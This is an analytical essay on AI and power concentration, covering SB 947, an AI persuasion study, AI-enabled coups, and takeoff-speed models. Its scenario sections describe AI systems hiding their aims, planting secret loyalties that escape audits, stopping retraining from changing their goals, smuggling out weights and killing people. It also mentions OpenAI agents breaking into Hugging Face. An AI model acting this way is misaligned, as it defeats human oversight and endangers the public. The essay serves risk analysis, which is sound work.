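On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect in July 2027. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a person's decision. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes such systems as typically predictive AI, so the law applies mostly to narrow tools.

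The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on such software to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies on it "primarily" must tell the worker so in writing and have a person corroborate the decision. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about them. Once someone shows that the employer used such software, the employer must prove it followed the rules.

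The human check could be weak, because a reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. A busy supervisor could reread the scan records, agree with them and sign, much as officials in Xinjiang filled in their forms. The penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large employer.

Another clause, more important for entrenchment, bars employers from using the software to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against them. Of all the uses of AI inside firms, this kind of prediction most resembles how police target dissidents. A company that could identify likely union organisers from their messages and shift swaps could dismiss them before a union formed, and its remaining workers would find it harder to resist anything else it did.

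### Persuasion by general-purpose models

Companies also try to change what people believe. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI does this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (first titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, June 2026). In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

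| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

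AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come mostly from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

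Every persuader in the study was a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT-5.4. The nearest narrow equivalent is Project Debater, which IBM built only to debate, and it could not match professional debaters. The study therefore supports the idea that human control may come through general-purpose models, but not the claim about narrow ones.

The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This decay hardly matters to a company seeking an immediate sale, but it makes a single conversation nearly useless for keeping public support over several years.

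### Whether a firm's position lasts

A shop that overcharges a customer by $2 is exploiting them, but it becomes entrenched only if its customers, workers, rivals or lawmakers lose some of their ability to constrain it.

There is a serious argument that AI concentrates power, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists among the dangers that can arise without any system misbehaving. A firm with more customers has more data, which improves its predictions and raises its profits, and it can spend those profits on attracting more customers. Only a few companies can afford the data centres that the largest models need, so a newcomer with a better idea may have to rent computers from the firm it hopes to replace. Dominant firms can also spend their profits on lobbying to weaken the laws that would limit their power.

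Google's search engine, a fairly narrow AI, is the best example. It had helped Google lead the market for some twenty years when a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled about nine in ten American queries. It had paid phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default, which denied rivals the user data they needed to improve.

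Competition may limit what sellers gain from personalised pricing. If a second seller offers the same map, it can win the tenth buyer by charging $9 instead of $10. The first can answer with $8, and the price falls towards zero however much either seller knows about the buyer. Competition no longer pushes the price down if rivals stop undercutting each other, which shared software may encourage. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging roughly this about its software, which recommended rents to competing landlords.

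Additional data also becomes less useful as a firm collects more. The error in a simple estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a shop with a hundred times as many customers as its rival has about a tenth of the error, and the rival's error may already be too small to matter. Personal data may add little to persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. A 2024 study found that messages tailored to a person's psychology worked significantly better, but a larger 2025 study found only small effects.

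Shoppers can leave a firm more easily than workers can. Someone who distrusts one grocer's app can usually shop elsewhere, but a packer in a town with one big warehouse may have nowhere else to work. If the next employer uses the same scoring software, changing jobs doesn't help much.

Lobbying has so far won firms delays and exemptions. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947 (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026) and to the bill that preceded it. Newsom vetoed the earlier bill in October 2025 as "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). It would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Later drafts of SB 947 dropped workers' right to sue (CalMatters,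 *SB 947*, 2026). New York's pricing bill lost customers' right to sue as well, and Consumer Reports blames industry-backed changes for the gaps in Maryland's. But California, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey all passed laws that firms did not want, and an entrenched industry could probably have prevented them.

Leading firms can also lose their position. The grocer A&P had about 16,000 shops around 1930 and remained America's largest retailer for decades, but it closed in 2015. Nokia lost its lead in mobile phones within a few years of the first iPhone. Google may be next, because chatbots have begun to compete with search. That competition was part of the reason Judge Mehta let Google keep its Chrome browser in 2025, though he ordered it to share some data with rivals. These examples only partly support the sceptics, because A&P's decline took half a century, and a company that needs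 to stay on top only until AGI arrives may not have to wait nearly that long.

The chatbots that threaten Google also give their makers a new source of power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that even if everyone could use the most persuasive models, their makers could still tilt public debate by deciding which positions the models will argue for. The decay in persuasion they measured would matter less to a company whose chatbot talks to the same people every week, as the most popular ones now do. The company's leaders would still be far from seizing a state, but they could use the chatbot to influence the voters who have so far made lawmakers restrain firms.

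## Seizing a state with AI

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs a lot of help. Police have to arrest the winner, soldiers have to guard the parliament, and clerks have to keep paying them all. Any of these people can refuse. When hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Assembly members got in and voted 190 to 0 against martial law, which ended by morning.

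Even a dictator needs soldiers, administrators and workers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that once AI can do their work, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

Relying on subordinates already causes rulers serious problems. The general who wins wars is also best placed to overthrow the government, so dictators often appoint mediocre people they can trust and govern badly as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, an essay by a co-author of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes how AI might help rulers watch their subordinates or replace them.

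China's Zero Trust system used AI to monitor officials, comparing more than 150 government databases and flagging 8,700 people for embezzlement and nepotism. Officials objected, and in 2019 local governments began to withdraw the system. Narrow AI was good enough to catch these officials, but the state still needed them and they could still resist.

Replacing state employees with AI has mostly got no further than announcements. A Russian minister has said AI could do the work of half the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to run half of federal operations within two years. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT says some of its newsreaders are AI-generated, but reading the news is one of the easier jobs to fake.

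### Loyalty and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors Davidson and colleagues identify is AI workers that are openly loyal to a single leader. A president could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey him personally, and publicly justify this by citing the cost of staff or a foreign threat.

Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. A developer might build AI systems that appear to serve their users but really serve someone else. An army could then test and buy a system that would one day follow another person's orders.

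The last is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. Suppose one company's AI becomes better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and only a few of its leaders can use it without restrictions. Those leaders would have something like a huge staff of brilliant advisers that nobody else could hire. Davidson and colleagues think this could happen if AI takes over AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

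### A president's route

The table divides a head of state's route into steps.

| Step | Capability needed | Could narrow AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace soldiers and officials | Doing their jobs without supervision | Partly. It can steer drones and sort tax returns, but it can't run a ministry |
| Make the systems obey the president personally | Following orders | Yes. The obstacles are legal and political |
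| Find and weaken opponents | Surveillance and reading messages | Mostly, though reading on a large scale needs general-purpose models |
| Seize the parliament and broadcasters | Acting together and coping with surprises | Probably not without many human helpers |
| Govern through strikes and resignations | Nearly all the work that officials do | No. This needs something close to AGI |

A president with loyal troops can use them to carry out the fourth step, as plotters always have. AI makes the most difference when the troops would refuse.

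### A company leader's route

The head of an AI company has no army, so this route takes longer. It begins when AI systems do most of the company's research, leaving few employees who might notice anything wrong. Narrow AI can't do this research because it involves too many kinds of work. In the scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, the leader then has these systems make the next generation secretly loyal to the leader. Each generation helps build the next and passes on the loyalty, until it reaches military systems.

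Creating a hidden loyalty takes less capability than automating research. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models with narrow hidden loyalties that have already been built at three sizes. Getting a company's models into government doesn't require AGI either, since agencies already use general-purpose models on classified networks.

The last step is much harder because the systems would have to control enough weapons, behave normally for years and then act together in a situation that nobody could describe in advance. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending AI systems against such tampering, ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the harder attacks to carry out. It rates insider threats in general as moderately likely and warns that executives may face unprecedented temptation when capabilities jump suddenly.

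### Before AGI or with it

On both routes, the steps that make human supporters unnecessary need AI close to AGI, so adequate tools (*s*) would arrive at about the same time as AGI (*g*). This weakens the claim that the danger from humans is greatest in the narrow period. But entrenchment (*e*) might take very little time, because a coup can be over in a night.

Still, narrow AI and general-purpose models could make a coup easier without replacing everyone involved. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* people exposes it is 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 0.7% for 500 people and 61% for 50. Automating nine tenths of the work, and so needing 50 people instead of 500, would help a plotter greatly even if the last tenth were still far from possible. These numbers are invented, and real plotters watch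 and imitate one another, so their decisions aren't independent. The remaining jobs may also be those where refusal matters most, such as firing on a crowd.

Davidson has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Nobody has staged one, so the estimate can't be checked against past cases.

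### States too strong or too weak

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, worry about who holds power even if nobody stages a coup. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. Acemoglu and Robinson call the state a "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes. A "despotic Leviathan" is too strong and suppresses people, while an "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights.

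Bullock and colleagues' account of government work explains why narrow AI would not be enough to replace officials. Earlier research suggested that narrow systems should decide alone only when a task is clear, simple and repeated, such as a routine calculation. For tasks that take judgement, they should help a person decide. Bullock and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Such a system could exercise that judgement itself and become an "artificial bureaucrat". They expect power to move to very few people if AGI is controllable and nobody deliberately builds in ways for others to share control.

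AI could also make law enforcement much stricter. Human drivers often slow down at an empty junction without fully stopping, and police usually ignore it. Tesla's driving software had learned this habit from people, and the company had to recall the software in 2022. Once machines record every minor offence, a government could punish every offence, or only those committed by its critics.

AGI might weaken the state instead if companies, criminals and citizens adopt it sooner than officials do. They could use it to create false identities or complicated financial structures. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also do more than any agency could track. Malicious groups could use AGI to organise an insurgency.

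In his 2026 commentary *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that frontier AI is eroding the state's monopoly on violence, and that governments will respond by taking control of the technology, as they did with tanks and missiles. He thinks the security risks are real but fears that government control will concentrate power in intelligence agencies or among political appointees. If so, fear of a state too weak to keep order would help produce a despotic one. Bullock and colleagues do not estimate how likely either outcome is, and they also describe benefits of AI, such as fairer tax audits and more chances for citizens to take part in decisions.

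### What might stop a coup

A would-be ruler might not be the only owner of powerful AI. If three companies have systems of similar quality, two can help expose or resist an attempt by the third's leader to seize power. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company leader could take over a state, as long as no company gets far ahead. The objection is weaker against a president, who already commands the army and can give the companies orders, and it would fail if the government merged the leading projects into one.

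Courts, parliaments and armies could also use AI to defend themselves. An auditor might use it to check every order sent to military systems, and a legislature might use it to read documents that its staff have no time for. But someone still has to act on what the AI finds, and during a coup they would have little time to do so. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a tax department's model identified fake firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, yet the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

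Preparing in secret is difficult too. The secret AI loyalty described in *AI-Enabled Coups* has to survive repeated testing and retraining, and any employee who found it could go to the press. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who could only question the models rarely found the loyalty. They did somewhat better when they knew whom it served, but still rarely found it. Monitoring the training data worked much better. A company can use this method to check itself, but outsiders can't if the company refuses to show them the data. A president who openly makes AI systems loyal to him doesn't need secrecy.

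Seizing a state also takes physical force, which a language model can't supply by itself. Ukraine made more than a million drones in 2024, but people flew nearly all of them, and other people built, charged and repaired them. Davidson and colleagues reply that coups have often succeeded with few troops, so a plotter may need only a small number of autonomous weapons at the right moment. That is a fair answer about taking a capital, but it is less convincing about keeping a large country, where millions of people can strike or stay at home. The ruler would then need AI and robots to do much of those people's work, which again points to AGI or something beyond it.

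*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* objects that AI won't free dictators from relying on people, because the systems will need a small staff of engineers and data scientists for at least the foreseeable future. Each engineer would have more power than an ordinary soldier, but a ruler could watch or bribe fifty engineers more easily than a whole army. If later systems could maintain themselves, the ruler wouldn't need the engineers either.

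### Safeguards and how far anyone has adopted them

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write rules against helping with coups, enforce them technically so that even senior staff can't get around them, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

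Companies have made the most progress on written rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train Claude. In it, the company asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This is very close to what Davidson and colleagues proposed. But Anthropic wrote the rule for its general models and says that some specialised ones don't fully fit the document. Training a model to follow a rule also doesn't guarantee that it will.

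The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" discourages companies from limiting how the government uses their AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *From Oversight to Coercion* points out that companies that keep such limits may lose ground to competitors that don't. Buying from several suppliers, as the Pentagon does, protects against a loyalty that one of them has hidden in its AI, but gives much less protection against misuse by the Pentagon itself.

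Existing laws barely address the use of AI to seize a state. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It also protects employees who report dangers, which could help someone who discovered a plot. But the law defines catastrophe mainly by deaths, injuries and damage to property, so a company could comply without considering a bloodless coup. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a single commander loyal to the coup's leaders could provide that judgement.

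In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei worried about too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he also called for new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

Access to frontier models seems to be narrowing. Leicht describes American officials limiting them to selected partners, for fear of cyberattacks and new pathogens. That may well be sensible, but it also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. One compromise would be to give access to courts, legislators and independent auditors but not to the public. However, the leaders who would have to approve this have the least reason to do so, because it would limit their own power.

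### Whether a human ruler would be worse

Even if people knew which danger would come first, they might care more about preventing the worse one. In the Forethought essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson tentatively argues that rule by AI would be less bad.

Davidson first compares ordinary AI with ordinary people. He expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person, because evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty when they could get away with it, while developers reward AI for being helpful and honest. Developers can also monitor an AI's training much more closely than parents or teachers can monitor a child.

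But an AI that seized power wouldn't be a typical one. Its training would have failed in at least one important respect, and its values might be very strange. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moral quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AI systems. If every person or AI system that scores below −2 seizes power, the people who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. In this example, the AI systems that seize power are worse than the people who do, even though AI systems are better on average.

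Davidson doesn't think this settles the matter, because whether an AI seizes power may depend less on its ultimate aims than on its willingness to accept correction and obey the law. Developers might fail to teach it that restraint but still give it fairly good values.

People who seize power are more likely than others to be narcissistic or ruthless, and they may act from revenge or sadism, motives Davidson thinks are less likely in AI. He also expects an AI able to take over the world to be competent enough to avoid disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler could avoid them too by following AI advice. But a ruler with absolute security and plenty of everything might have less reason to mistreat people.

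The case is weakest where it reasons from today's AI to future AI. Davidson acknowledges that developers may train later systems mostly on automated tasks that reward finishing the job, with little attention to kindness. Such a system might use the world's resources for something of almost no value to people. It's also difficult to tell a kind system from one that has learned to seem kind. A human ruler, however cruel, would probably still value friendship, pleasure and the survival of at least some people. Davidson's conclusion is defensible, but it depends on training having gone fairly well even though it failed to prevent a takeover.

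### What AI researchers worry about

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents rated how much concern, from none to extreme, each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population", 73% chose substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly was not among the five scenarios that worried researchers most.

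The survey does not establish that researchers think tyranny is more dangerous than loss of control. The scenario about rulers specifies no minimum amount of harm, and something like it had already happened in Xinjiang, whereas the scenario about goals describes a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, but they did not ask for the probability of a permanent human dictatorship.

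Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett made a more even comparison in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They contacted 135 specialists in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and judge how likely it was that each of several scenarios was the cause. The scenarios included deliberate misuse, war, and others in which AI systems gained power over people. The specialists disagreed considerably about which was most likely. The sample was small and came largely from organisations that study these dangers. As in the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents were not asked which danger would come first.

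## Scenarios of a sudden takeover and the speed of AI progress

The rival claim, that general AI would cut short any period of human control, depends on how fast AI progresses. Two works from 2025 describe in detail how AI might take power. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month forecast published online in April. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September, includes a shorter story. It is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that has long warned about superintelligence.

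### Agent-4 and Sable

*AI 2027* imagines a leading company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models to be good at AI research, so that each one helps build the next. Early in 2026 this makes its algorithms improve 50% faster than they otherwise would. In January 2027 a model named Agent-2 triples the pace. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to hack into other computers and copy itself there if it escaped. By the middle of that year, progress is ten times as fast as people could manage alone. Agent-4 arrives in September and does AI research better than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human speed.

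Agent-4 has aims of its own and hides them. Researchers find signs that it is deceiving them, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. A committee of ten officials and executives must decide whether to keep using it, knowing that China's leading company is close behind. The story then splits into two endings.

In one ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. Agent-5 gives such good advice that the government comes to depend on it, and officials let it build robot factories to keep up with China. China does much the same with its own AI, and the two systems negotiate a peace treaty that really serves their own interests. By 2030 they no longer need people, and they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down, shuts off Agent-4 and builds safer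 models. People keep control, but the committee holds most of it.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, Galvanic, one of several competing companies, builds an AI called Sable, which thinks better the more chips it has. Galvanic runs Sable for a night on about 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve some famous mathematical problems. During the night, Sable works out that its aims differ from its makers' and finds a way to stop further training from changing its aims. It then behaves normally until Galvanic rents it out to other companies. Copies of Sable at those companies smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and start running it on chips that nobody monitors.

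Sable steals money, recruits people to work for it and holds back rival AI projects. Later it releases an engineered virus that causes cancer in many of the people it infects. With so many people dead or ill, the survivors hand more and more of their work to AI. Sable then makes itself vastly more intelligent, and nobody can stop it.

| | *AI 2027*, ending without a slowdown | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
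|---|---|---|
| Who holds power beforehand | The American and Chinese governments and one leading company | Ordinary governments and several competing companies |
| How the system gets ahead | AI does more and more of the research on the next AI | One night on a huge number of chips, then an escape |
| When it stops cooperating | It deceives its makers in 2027 and kills people in 2030 | It plots from the first night and acts in secret once it escapes |
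| How long the stages last | Eight months from Agent-2 to Agent-4, then nearly three years | Hours to form a plan, then a much longer time gathering resources |

Neither story begins with a tyranny built on narrow AI, so both describe a takeover with little exploitation before it. But Sable gets its power by escaping, while a frightened government gives Agent-5 most of its power, which takes longer and gives people more chances to change their minds. Even in the ending of *AI 2027* where everyone dies, *k*, the time from AGI to a takeover, could be close to three years if the takeover is dated to the killing. It is much shorter if the takeover is dated to when officials can no longer overrule Agent-5, a moment outsiders would find hard to identify.

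The writers make different claims about their scenarios. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant theirs as a forecast, based on trends in the data and about 25 war games. They think the events they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. In November 2025 they added that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates (with even odds of AGI coming earlier or later) were somewhat later.

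Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow their plot. They compare the situation to a game against a strong chess program, in which nobody can predict the moves but almost anyone can predict the winner. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, while Sable starts with none. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how Sable would get them.

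### Waiting until it is safe to disobey

Both systems behave well while people can still shut them down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If a weak system has aims that its makers would reject, it does best by cooperating, since they would retrain or delete it if they knew its aims. It stops cooperating once it is strong enough to win. The makers therefore learn little from good behaviour in tests, because a system that shares their aims would behave the same way.

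The argument assumes that the system judges its own strength well and can keep a secret. Agent-4 can't, and its makers catch it before it could win a fight. Something like that seems more likely to me than a perfect deception, although—

as the committee's vote suggests—a warning helps only if people act on it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a warning of this kind, from systems far too weak to take over anything.

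### What a lead is worth

To take power over everyone, a system also needs what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that whether the first project gets one depends mostly on the speed of the takeoff. Competing projects often finish within a few months or years of one another. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader may finish before anyone else starts, but if it lasts twenty years, several projects will probably go through it together. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this monopoly didn't let it dominate the Soviet Union.

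Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take seriously the possibility of such a lead but cite people who doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Others expect spies to make any lead short-lived, and in the *AI 2027* scenario Chinese agents steal one of OpenBrain's models.

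The leading companies in 2026 were also closer together than OpenBrain and its rivals. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is AI Futures Project's new version of its *AI 2027* scenario, in which two competitors are only one month behind. Whether a one-month lead matters depends on how quickly the software is improving.

### A model of accelerating research

A simple model captures the main idea. Let *R* be all the research done so far and *S* the quality of AI software, and suppose that

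*S* = *R*^*r*

The number *r* measures how much software improves as total research grows. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, a fourfold improvement takes sixteen times the research. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good also does research twice as fast.

For *S* to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but the research goes twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take 12 months.

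| *r* | Length of the first five doublings, in months | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | Progress keeps slowing down |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays steady |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | All further doublings fit inside about 41 months |

In the last row, the software becomes infinitely good in under three and a half years, which nobody working on these models seems to expect. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats such a date as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality at some earlier point. The model could still describe a good part of the rise.

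The model also quantifies Bostrom's argument about leads. With *r* at 2, a company three months ahead starts with software about 15% better than its rival's. Its software is four times as good by month 38 and sixteen times as good by month 40, though the rival is still only three months behind. Even with a one-month lead, the software advantage grows from 5% to a factor of four by month 40. With *r* at 0.5, a three-month lead gives an advantage of only about 7% after three years.

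The model omits the chips that researchers need to test their ideas and sets no limit on how good software can get. It also assumes that AI can do every part of the research, but a few tasks that still need people could hold up the rest. And *r* would have to fall below 1 eventually, as the easy improvements ran out. *AI 2027* similarly suggests that if research suddenly went a hundred times faster, the cost of training a given model might halve only five to ten times before levelling off.

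Ord looks at how long it takes for one AI system to help build a better one. He shows that, however large each improvement is, progress can't become infinite by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. A large training run now takes three months or more. If no doubling could take less than three months, then with *r* at 2 progress would reach that limit in the third year and continue at a sixteenfold gain every year. Such a limit would therefore still allow a very fast takeoff. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle at a high steady rate and finally level off.

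He also points out that many such models measure the efficiency of AI, not its intelligence. If a company's software became a thousand times more efficient, it could run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but they might be no smarter than before.

### How strong the loop is in 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (September 2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, review the evidence on whether the loop could take off. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. They use earlier estimates that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. From the averages, they calculate that once AI did all the research, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

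Their version of the model predicts slightly faster progress than the simple one because, with its parameter values, doubling the research workforce more than doubles the rate of discovery. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, since researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same *r* in the simple model, each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up still takes only about two years.

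The value of *r* is a bigger problem. The 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of them *r* could be below 1, in which case progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from the chips. Chan and colleagues mention limited evidence that a lack of chips could prevent an explosion, if the experiments that matter keep growing along with the largest models. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this.

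All of these calculations start from the point when AI does all the research, which it doesn't do yet. The best public measurements of how close it is come from Anthropic. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. These figures cover only one company, which measured itself and used its own models for the ratings behind the 26%. Writing code is also easier to automate than deciding what to study. But measurement error is unlikely to explain a rise from about 1% to 26% in about half a year.

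Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop of AI improving AI already sustains itself, so that progress would speed up even if companies added no more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling training efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must roughly double research productivity, so each point must raise productivity by about 15%.

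The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when the benefit was probably close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the benefit, so the figure may be lower still.

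An average can hide a recent change, though. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return has been rising. Their result is decent evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, but only weak evidence that one will not have begun by 2028.

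They also raise the possibility that AI might improve very quickly at work a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at everything else. Such an AI could be a superb hacker but fairly bad at politics. Sable might manage with those skills for a while, but Agent-5 needs to win over officials and run factories.

### A benchmark that jumped and an index that didn't

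AI progress in 2026 looks much faster on ARC-AGI-3 than on Epoch's index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September on the foundation's standard set-up. With memory features that OpenAI had designed, Astra scored 99.9%. Epoch's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the trend of 14 a year that Epoch reports since September 2024.

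The two are compatible. A high jumper who improves by a centimetre a month can fail to clear a two-metre bar for years and then, within a few months, clear it nearly every time. A single benchmark is like that bar, whereas an index of many benchmarks measures the gradual improvement. The gap between Astra's two scores also shows how much can depend on the software around a model.

Progress can be fast even when the index rises steadily. Ord gives the example of chess, where computers' ratings have risen in roughly a straight line while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues treat Epoch's index in a similar way, so a straight line on it means that ability multiplies at a constant rate, as in the row of the simple model where *r* equals 1. If the loop were accelerating, the line should bend upwards. It did bend around April 2024, when Epoch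 says the rise became about 90% faster, but it has been fairly straight since then. Companies also spent far more on chips and staff each year, so some of that steady progress came from higher spending rather than from the loop.

The index is the better guide to when AGI will arrive, and so to which danger comes first, though the benchmark may better reflect how people would experience that arrival. A government could see AI fail at a dangerous task for years, then have only a few months between the first partial success and reliable performance.

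### The case for gradual change

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument for a slow takeoff in a 2018 essay. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the world, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that will already have changed a great deal. Those who expect a sudden jump point to human evolution, in which a fairly small change from an ape's brain led to cities and rockets. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies work hard on the abilities that make money.

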